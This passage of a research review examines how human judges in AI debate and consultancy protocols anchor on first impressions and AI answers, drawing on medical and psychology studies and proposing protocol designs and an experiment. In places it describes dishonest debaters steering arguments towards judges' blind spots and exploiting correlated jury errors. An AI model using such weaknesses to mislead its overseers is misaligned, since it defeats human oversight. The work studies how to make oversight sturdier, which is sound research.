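That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two thirds of wrong answers would fail on at least one claim, which would lower her confidence sharply. Across all wrong answers, the average log odds of someone who knew these percentages would fall. In the experiment the average rose, so people must have misjudged the evidence, unless the dozen or so questions that GPT-4 got wrong were unusually misleading. They may not have known how plausible a wrong legal or medical answer can look, in which case they would have made the same mistake about an answer from anyone, not just an AI.

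Confirmation bias would mean that people read the same fact differently depending on which answer they already favoured. To test for it, researchers would need to give the same search results to people who had seen opposite answers from the AI, or no answer. In this experiment, everyone in the main groups saw the AI's answer before doing any research and chose what to look up. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a biased search from a biased reading of the results, or either from ordinary updating on facts that happened to support the wrong side.

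Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without help from AI. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the others, though with ten people the true figure could plausibly be nine points higher or lower. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled people towards the AI's own score of 75%, which helped the weakest researchers and may have held back the best.

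### Implicit consultancy

These experiments deliberately showed people the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that evaluators may be in much the same position even when nobody shows it to them. If they know, or think they can guess, what a model would claim, that belief will influence them before any debate or critique begins. They call this an *implicit consultancy* effect. Their example is an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones its developers intended. The evaluator knows what the model claims, knows that the model is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that would like the claim to be true.

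When one model argues both sides of a debate, a judge who suspects that the model's own answer is A may discount its case for B as something the rules required it to produce. Hiding the model's answer from the judge would not help if she can guess it.

An AI's answer gives the evaluator real information, unlike the loaded dice in the sentencing experiments. If the model is right 75% of the time, she is justified in starting at 75% for its answer. She goes wrong only if she gives the answer more weight than that or lets it affect how she reads the other evidence. A better model makes the problem harder, because deferring to it is correct more often and evaluators get less practice at catching errors.

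Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

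### Whether the person or the AI goes first

If seeing an AI's answer influences people, an obvious precaution is to have them write down their own first. Early work on this came from medicine and from online studies of decision aids. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, described the possible errors with a weighted version of Bayes' rule. In log odds, it is

$$L=\gamma L_0+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{data}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{AI}}$$

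where $L_0$ is the person's prior, $\ell_{\text{data}}$ is the strength of the evidence she sees for herself and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the AI's answer as evidence. An ideal judge has all three weights at 1. Anchoring on the AI means that $\beta$ is above 1. Someone who has already settled on her own answer might make the opposite mistake and have $\beta$ below 1. Asking for her answer first could therefore cure one error by introducing the other.

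Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists each examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's opinion alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion and could then make changes. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The difference was significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.07), but other measures of agreement with the AI pointed the same way.

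The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. If the radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis before deciding would have disagreed equally often without it, they must have adopted it in very roughly a fifth of those cases (calculated from the published agreement rates). A commitment effect would produce a gap of about this size, but effort could also explain it, since changing a diagnosis meant going back over an image the radiologist had already finished with.

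People who saw the AI's opinion at once were 91% accurate, and those who diagnosed first were 90% accurate. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the first group did better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). So diagnosing first seems to have made people less responsive to both good and bad advice. The difference was larger when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right far more often, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

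The radiologists who diagnosed first in this experiment both recorded a verdict and looked at the image without seeing the AI's opinion, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. An earlier experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), comes closer to separating them. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it to appear, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Those who waited had time to form an opinion but did not record one.

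When the AI was wrong, people using these three designs followed its advice on which ingredient to remove 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that recording an answer had any effect beyond that of a delay. However, this was a weak test because only about 45 people used each design.

When the AI was wrong, people using the three designs picked the right ingredient less often than people with no AI (27% of the time against 49%), but more often than people who saw the advice immediately (8%). Over all questions, they did better than people with no AI (57% against 42%) and about the same as people who saw the advice immediately (56%). These figures imply that when the AI was right, they did slightly worse than people who saw the advice immediately, at about 67% against 72%.

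Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 participants to predict whether students would pass a course. They kept the AI's prediction in view and varied only the time participants had. On some trials, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction by the AI. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other trials, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had. More time therefore helped people reject bad advice, even though they had seen it before recording any answer of their own.

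### Newer tests of the same question

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors could use the AI's analysis of a case from the start. Others first wrote their own assessment using conventional resources, then gave it to the AI and received a comparison of the two opinions. Doctors who started with the AI's analysis scored 85% on average, and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in favour of writing an assessment first to 8 points in favour of starting with the AI. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (p = 0.026).

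Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the doctors who answered first often changed their answers. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The radiologists had received only a flag and a confidence score for each finding. The doctors received reasons and a list of disagreements, and had to say whether they would revise or keep each answer. A debate judge also receives reasons, so she would probably behave more like the doctors.

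Letting the AI see the doctor's first answer caused a different problem. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written, but the transcripts suggested that it hadn't. An AI that has read the doctor's answer may repeat a version of it to her as a second opinion. Hiding her answer from the AI until it had written its analysis would remove this problem, which is unrelated to her reluctance to reverse herself.

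Other studies show that seeing a wrong answer first can make people much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the next ones.

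Advice can also remove doubt that people should have kept. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice made people 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgment. It also lowered their accuracy by 18 points, while their confidence rose by 46 points. A debate judge who loses her doubts this way may stop asking questions too soon.

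But people don't always defer more to an AI than to a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers checking a first reader's opinion of a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (81% against 85%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

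Forcing people to think before they accept advice has a mixed record too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three ways of doing this failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, compared with three times as likely if they had overridden it at random. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

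Going first may have the same limitation. In the experiments with radiologists and doctors, people who went first relied less on the AI but were not clearly more accurate. Going first could still be worthwhile in AI training, because training can strengthen any kind of error that reliably gets past evaluators, and average accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts every question equally. A developer might accept losing some good advice to catch more of those errors. The evidence that evaluators who go first catch more of them comes mainly from one small experiment with radiologists and one with meal photographs.

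### How much people discount advice

Psychologists have measured resistance to advice directly, using a procedure that they call the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains, a person gives an initial answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice as

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

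If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, hears 60% from an adviser and settles on 46%, the weight on the advice is 0.3, because the estimate moved 6 of the 20 points towards the adviser's. A weight of about 0.3 is typical, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The best weight is 0.5 when the adviser is independent and just as good as the person advised.

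A better adviser deserves more weight. If both make independent errors that average out to zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{self}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{adviser}}$, the best weight for the advice is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{self}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{self}}^2+\sigma_{\text{adviser}}^2}$$

so an AI whose errors are half as large as the person's deserves a weight of 0.8. Someone who splits the difference with such an AI may seem open-minded but is still discounting good advice.

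This drawback appears in a recent trial with kidney specialists' cases, the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it, but GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Doctors who had been right at first rarely became wrong after seeing the AI's suggestions. Doctors with AI help did worse than GPT-5 alone because they didn't adopt enough of its right answers.

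The discount looks like a commitment effect, but this procedure can't establish that it is one. People may favour their own estimate because they know the reasons behind it and can't see the adviser's, or because they are confident in it. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. They would be right to do so if their confidence was justified.

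A bigger obstacle is that the formula needs a first estimate, so the typical weight of 0.3 describes only people who have just recorded one. We don't know what the weight would be for people who haven't. Researchers do have good reason to ask for a first estimate. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that if a person's only answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced her.

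Rosbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, wait two weeks, and then estimate again with an AI's prediction in view. By then, few could have remembered their earlier numbers well enough to defend them. Their earlier estimates had only slightly more weight in their final estimates than the AI's predictions did.

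The experts may have discounted advice less because they hadn't just recorded an answer, but they also differed from the participants in older studies, who mostly took advice from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.54, so AI advice may get more weight in medicine. The experts' openness to advice also led to errors. In about 7% of cases, they had been right on their own and then accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

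### Critiques of an AI's output

If first impressions persist, a critique has to overcome the impression that the AI's answer has already made. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether critiques help. Raters looked for flaws in short summaries of longer texts and rated each summary from 1 to 7. Some raters also saw up to eight model-written criticisms and could adopt any of them with a click.

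The critiques clearly affected raters' judgment. Raters found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries on their own and 78% with help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9. They did more than blindly accept whatever the critic wrote. When a person had planted a flaw in a summary, raters found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who planted the flaws judged about the same share of the raters' criticisms to be valid in both groups (73% without help and 71% with it).

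*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied experienced programmers reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. When they had help, the AI's critique was already in the box where they would write their own. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. This could be a sign of anchoring, if the AI's critique determined what the reviewers looked for. But reviewers without help made fewer comments overall, so the critique didn't reduce how much they reported. Teams of people and AI also invented fewer bugs than the AI did alone.

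The same project found a bias towards one's own work. Some programmers inserted a bug into the code, described it, and then rated their description alongside three AI critiques. They typically rated their own description higher than other people later did. A rater who writes a review before seeing the AI's might overrate her own in the same way, though she would at least have looked for problems that the AI missed.

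*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) added further layers of criticism by having people evaluate an AI's answers, then its critiques of answers, and so on. On one set of mathematics questions, the AI's answers were right 46% of the time, people's critiques 53% of the time, and people's critiques of critiques 56% of the time. People's confidence also generally rose from stage to stage. They had more to read at each stage, so these gains can't show how they would have treated the same critique if they had already committed to a rating.

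Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues describe asking raters for a rating before the critique appeared, and neither team varied when it appeared. Research on critiques with human raters seems to have no equivalent yet of the who-goes-first experiments in medicine.

Saunders and colleagues nevertheless supply most of what such an experiment would need. They used different raters with and without critiques, so the drop in the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 shows the critiques' effect on people who had no earlier rating to defend. A third group could rate each summary first, then read the same critiques and rate it again. If this group's final average were 5.3, the first rating would have reduced the critiques' effect by more than half.

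## Protocol designs that delay, hide or separate the verdict

A developer can't stop a judge from forming an impression after the first round, but can decide when she has to answer, who sees her answer and whether she makes the final decision. The table lists the main designs that researchers have used or proposed.

| Design | What it could reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict until the judge has read every turn | Recorded and visible verdicts | No early stopping, no baseline |
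| Compulsory extra round | Stopping too soon | More reading |
| Verdict hidden from the debaters | Visible verdict | Debaters may miss a misunderstanding |
| Simultaneous statements, swapped order | Advantage from going first | Last-round claims go unanswered |
| Arguments for both answers before questioning | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Less trust in right answers |
| Written reasons against one's own leaning | Private leaning | A few minutes per debate |
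| Early verdicts from a separate group | Recorded verdict | More judges, no view of individual changes |
| Fresh judge reads the transcript | Recorded and visible verdicts | A second person, who can't ask questions |
| Independent votes before discussion | Anchoring on other judges | Several judges per question |

### Making the judge wait

Liu and colleagues used the strictest form of delay in their detective debates, where the answer box appeared only after the last turn. The judge then has no early verdict to defend, and the debaters have none to react to. But the judge can still lean towards one side, and the first speaker may still have had an advantage in those debates. Nobody has shown that waiting makes debate judges more open to late evidence. In the closest test, Engel and colleagues' mock jurors reached much the same verdicts whether or not they had stated a leaning halfway through.

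Delaying the verdict adds reading time, because the judge has to finish the debate even if the first round settled it. It also doesn't guarantee that she reads attentively. Liu and colleagues set a minimum viewing time for each turn and still had to exclude 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

Michael and colleagues proposed a lighter rule after analysing their judges' mistakes. Judges would have to wait at least one more round before giving a verdict, both after round one and after any change in their preferred answer. In the study's debates between people, a third of the wrong verdicts came at one of those two moments. If the extra round had corrected all of these without changing any right verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%, but the real gain would probably be smaller.

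An extra round adds only a minute or so of reading, since the two debaters together wrote about 1,300 characters a round. It may not help much, though. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues used AI judges to compare full debates with debates that ended after the openings. In three such comparisons, error rates were only 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points lower with full debates. Human judges might gain more from another round because they are less able than AI judges to check a debater's claims themselves.

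A compulsory second round doesn't require an early verdict, because it applies to everyone. The rule that extends the debate when a judge changes her mind does require one, because the software needs a record of which answer she prefers after each round, and giving that answer might commit her to it. The rule also needs a limit, or a judge who hovers around 50% could keep the debate going indefinitely.

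Michael and colleagues also suggested rewarding accuracy more. Doubling the reward while keeping the same penalty for each round would raise the stopping point from 96% to about 98% for a judge who expects the next round to favour one side by 4 to 1. If an early verdict has halved her sensitivity, the stopping point would rise from 81% to about 92%, so she would no longer stop after an opening that left her 83% sure. This assumes that judges follow the scoring rule, but the judges in their study often stopped sooner than they should have under it.

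### Hiding the verdict from the debaters

The judge can enter a probability every round without showing it to the debaters. She then doesn't have to reverse herself in front of them, and they can't tailor their speeches to her latest number. Hiding the number may do little to reduce her own reluctance to change it, though, because Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests that an audience adds little to the effect of writing an answer down. Hiding it may do more to change how the debaters behave. No experiment with human judges seems to have varied only whether the debaters see the judge's probability.

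The drawback is that an honest debater may not notice a misunderstanding like the one in the debate about the Russian spy. But the debater there needed the judge's reason, and the 70% figure added little to it. A developer could therefore show debaters the judge's comments and questions and withhold only her probabilities. Comments can also reveal which way she leans, though less precisely.

Hiding interim numbers from the debaters also works only within a single debate. Their training rewards still depend on the final verdicts, so over thousands of debates they can learn which openings persuade judges without seeing those numbers.

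Developers can also hide information from the judge. Under the ideal conditions that Recchia and colleagues describe, the judge has neutral priors and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. Assigning the sides at random helps to hide this, unless she can guess what the model would have said.

### Balancing what the judge hears

When both debaters write at the same time, neither can respond to the other's argument from that round. Michael and colleagues used this format for opening statements. In later rounds the debaters took turns, but the judge saw neither speech until both had been submitted. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so showing each speech as it arrived could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

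Khan and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously in every round, as did Carro and colleagues. The drawback is that neither side can reply to what the other writes in the last round. Banning new evidence in that round, as Liu and colleagues did for rebuttals, would reduce this problem.

The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so researchers often swap the order for half the judges. This stops a bias towards the first speech from systematically helping one answer, and stops training from rewarding a debater for being read first. Individual judges are still just as biased, and training would still reward striking openings, which both debaters can learn to write.

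Another option is to alternate the debaters' order within a debate. Carro and colleagues did something similar with panels of AI judges, who read each other's first-round contributions in one order and their second-round contributions in reverse, so that every contributor had the same average position. With two debaters, alternating gives them the same average position only if the number of rounds is even.

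When the anchor is the AI's own answer, the developer can give the judge a short case for each answer before she questions the model. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read both cases moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but they did not reliably do better overall. The design makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than doubting a right one.

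Writing reasons against one's own leaning is the only design in the table that addresses the leaning directly. The evidence for it is mixed. Arguing for the opposite conclusion helped in O'Brien's and Simon's experiments, but pointing out flaws in each item did not help Carbone's jurors. This suggests asking judges, just before the final verdict, to explain how everything they have read would fit together if the answer they lean against were right.

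However, a judge has to identify her leaning before she can argue against it, and identifying it might commit her to it. A developer could avoid this by asking every judge for the best explanation assuming each answer is correct in turn.

### Using different people to measure and to decide

Early and final verdicts can come from different people. One randomly chosen group could answer after reading only the question, or only round one, and another group after reading the whole debate. The difference in accuracy estimates what the debate added, without anyone having to answer twice.

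Comparing separate groups shows only the net change in accuracy. In the COVID-19 debates, it would have shown the seven-point rise but not the 43 cases in which a judge gave up a right answer. It also requires more people. To estimate the rise as precisely as the 448 repeated judgments did, researchers would need about 770 judgments in each group, assuming the judgments are independent.

Alternatively, one person can question the debaters while another reads the finished transcript and decides. The software removes the questioner's probabilities from the transcript, so the fresh judge has no earlier verdict to defend. Schultze and colleagues provide indirect support. They found that people responsible for a failing decision, unlike people who were not responsible, interpreted new information in its favour. The fresh judge may also lose little by not asking questions, since Khan and colleagues'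 judges were equally accurate with and without interaction.

But the questioner's leaning still affects the transcript. If she favoured A and never asked how much fuel the captain had, the fresh judge may never learn that the tank was half full. If she ended the debate after round one, the fresh judge certainly won't learn this, so the number of rounds should be fixed. The design also suits debate better than consultancy, where the opposing case comes out only if the questioner asks for it.

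In recursive debate, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones and the human rules on only one of them. In an online comment, Marie Buhl, writing as marie db, explains that the debaters pick the subclaim they are most likely to win on, and the verdict on it counts as the verdict on the whole debate. She thinks people probably find smaller problems easier to judge. A judge who sees only the subclaim also has no earlier view of the larger question to protect. But a dishonest debater would look for a subclaim on which first impressions mislead.

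### Juries and the errors they share

In the simplest jury design, several people read the debate alone and vote privately, and software counts the votes, so no juror can anchor on another's opinion. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* (van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw, 2014) found that having more than one person consider a criminal case reduced errors, and that they didn't need to deliberate about every case.

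Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. He warns that they help only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, counting their votes can amplify it. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives a formula for how correlation limits the benefit. The variance of the panel's error is proportional to

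$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

where $K$ is the number of judges, $\varepsilon$ is each one's error rate and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, nine judges reduce this variance only as much as 2.6 independent judges would, and a panel of any size is worth at most 3.3. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes.

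Jurors who all hear the same debater first could easily share a bias towards that debater. As an invented example, suppose each juror is right 75% of the time when the true side speaks first and 45% of the time when it speaks second, and that the jurors are otherwise independent. If all nine members of a jury hear the true side second, the majority is right only 38% of the time, compared with 45% for a single juror. If five hear one order and four hear the other, the majority is right 71% to 78% of the time, depending on which order the five hear. A developer who is paying for a jury should therefore vary the order between jurors, which adds almost no expense when the debaters write simultaneously.

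Carro and colleagues describe four questions about jury design that Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata raised in another 2026 paper: how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how much jurors should differ from one another, whether they should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that their own human panels gained nothing from deliberating after they had read the debate.

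UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists testing whether to give confident judges more weight among its research priorities. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, which about 28% of them did. But if recording an early verdict makes judges surer of it without making them more accurate, weighting by confidence would give the most committed judges the most influence. A developer who wants to weight votes this way has an extra reason not to ask for early verdicts.

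Proposals on judge error have so far included little about the timing of verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, notes that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of anchoring to judgements of open-ended text. UK AISI's eight examples of open problems on systematic human error include whether raters should discuss their preferences before rating and whether more time to reflect would help, but not when a judge should first commit to an answer.

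### Protocols that allow for wrong verdicts

Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate occasional mistakes by judges. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out an argument that a developer could use to show that a system trained by debate is safe. The online summary of the same name limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a small number of mistakes is acceptable. Occasional random errors by judges might be acceptable in such settings. Co-author Geoffrey Irving says that systematic human error remains a weak point, and he sketches a possible response in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

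In Irving's protocol, Alice defends a statement, Bob attacks it, and people answer the small questions on which Alice's argument depends. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks certain questions as unreliable, and he can replace the human answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. The rule has to satisfy

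$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(R(x)=1\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution of questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any such replacement. She therefore can't win by relying on human errors, provided that they are as rare as Irving assumes.

The right distribution $\mu$ is hard to specify because trained debaters may steer towards the questions that judges get wrong. If an early impression misleads judges on 0.5% of ordinary questions, it could still mislead them on over 50% of the questions they actually receive. Irving raises this problem but doesn't settle it.

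Measuring against ordinary questions would let Bob mark all the dangerous ones, but might also let him overrule every answer an honest Alice needs. Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on the post and asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get better answers by spending more time and expertise, and that otherwise they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little.

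Irving's assumption covers errors in unknown places, and he hopes developers can deal with errors in known places by other means. Researchers at least know where to look for a commitment effect, because it should do harm when the side leading after round one is wrong.

### When an early verdict is worth its risk

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's output may protect a judge from the AI's influence, but it may also make her too slow to accept good advice, as may have happened with the veterinary radiologists. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the judge knew when she answered.

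An expert checking an AI's diagnosis has evidence of her own, and writing down her reading before she sees the AI's preserves it. A judge who hasn't read the story being debated, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, can only guess at first, so recording her answer does little to protect her from the debaters' influence and gives her little to defend. An answer recorded after round one mostly reflects what the debaters have just said. It comes too late to protect the judge from their opening arguments and may prolong the influence of those arguments. Of the early verdicts a protocol might ask for, this one seems the hardest to justify as a help to the judge.

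Giving the judge time alone with the question might provide some of the protection even if the judge records no decision first. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who had to decide first, though the groups were small.

However, early verdicts are useful for measuring how far judges change their minds. Recchia and colleagues needed a first probability from each person to calculate how much the AI's answer and the research had changed that person's estimate. A developer with a steady flow of debates could ask a random tenth of the judges for an early verdict. If asking made judges less responsive, it would affect only those judges' debates. Comparing their final verdicts with the other judges' would gradually show whether asking makes a difference.

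The judge's current probability can also help determine when to stop a debate. A fixed number of rounds removes that need but wastes time on easy questions. Alternatively, an observer could follow the debate, record probabilities and end the debate once the probabilities settle, while the judge records nothing until the end. This doubles the reading, and the observer might stop too early for the same reasons a judge might. Requiring at least two rounds would reduce that risk.

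If the judge herself has to give an early verdict, she should probably give it privately, as a probability, and be reminded that more evidence is coming. Miller and colleagues asked for something similar in their gambling experiment and found no sign that it entrenched people. This evidence is indirect because nobody has compared asking for a probability with forcing a choice in an AI debate.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

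To test whether recording a verdict commits debate judges to it, researchers could use fixed speeches and control which side leads early. In one version of each question, round one would favour the false answer and the best evidence for the true answer would come in round three. The other version would swap the two answers. In the captain's debate, half the judges would read about the fuel gauge first and the half-full tank last, and the other half would read them in the reverse order. The researchers would adjust the speeches in a pilot study until about half of the judges who gave no early verdict chose the side that round one favoured.

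After round one, a random half of the judges in each version would give an answer and a probability. The rest would spend the same amount of time on a task that required no opinion, such as copying out a quotation. Judges would see their instruction only at that point, as in Bronfman and colleagues' number task, so both groups would have read round one in the same way. Everyone would know from the start that there were three rounds, and the debaters would not see the early answers.

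The main outcome would be how often judges finally choose the side that round one favoured, whether or not it is right. If recording a verdict commits people, they should choose that side more often. Suppose that 50% of the judges without an early verdict choose it, and 60% of those with one. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for these proportions and $\bar p$ for their average, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided 5% test requires

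$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 390$$

judges in each group, or 780 in total. At the $4.50 base payment that Liu and colleagues offered, they would cost about $3,500 before bonuses and fees.

Comparing accuracy could require thousands of judges per group, because commitment preserves both right and wrong answers, and the effects on accuracy partly cancel out. Measuring how often judges choose the side that led after round one avoids this cancellation, since both effects increase that rate.

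The figure of 390 is optimistic in one respect, because some judges will lean against the side that round one favours. If 20% do, recording will tend to hold them to the other side, and a ten-point commitment effect will appear as a difference of only six points. Detecting that would take about 1,100 judges per group. The pilot study should therefore also look for openings that sway nearly everyone. If the smaller experiment found no difference between the two groups, the 95% interval would extend about seven points either way, so the result would rule out only large effects.

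With both versions, the researchers could also test whether recording does more harm when a falsehood leads than good when the truth leads. That comparison needs about four times as many judges to detect a difference of the same size. The experiment should cover at least a dozen questions, because a result from three or four might depend on quirks of those stories.

Extra groups could separate the other effects. The researchers could tell one group that another participant will see their early answer after the debate, which would make the verdict public without changing any speeches. Another group would see an earlier judge's answer instead of giving their own, to test for anchoring. The researchers could also include debates in which round three agrees with round one, to test whether committed judges discount all later evidence or only evidence against their early answer.

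UK AISI also calls for experiments on whether small changes to a protocol can produce drastically different results. Adding an answer box after round one is a very small change. An experiment with fixed speeches would measure its effect in typical debates but not in the worst case, a limitation Carro and colleagues acknowledge about their own fixed assignments. A debater trained against judges who commit to an early verdict might find opening speeches that hold them to that verdict far more firmly than anything the researchers wrote. To test that, researchers would have to train one set of debaters on judges who record an early verdict and another on judges who don't, then compare how often each set wins with false answers.
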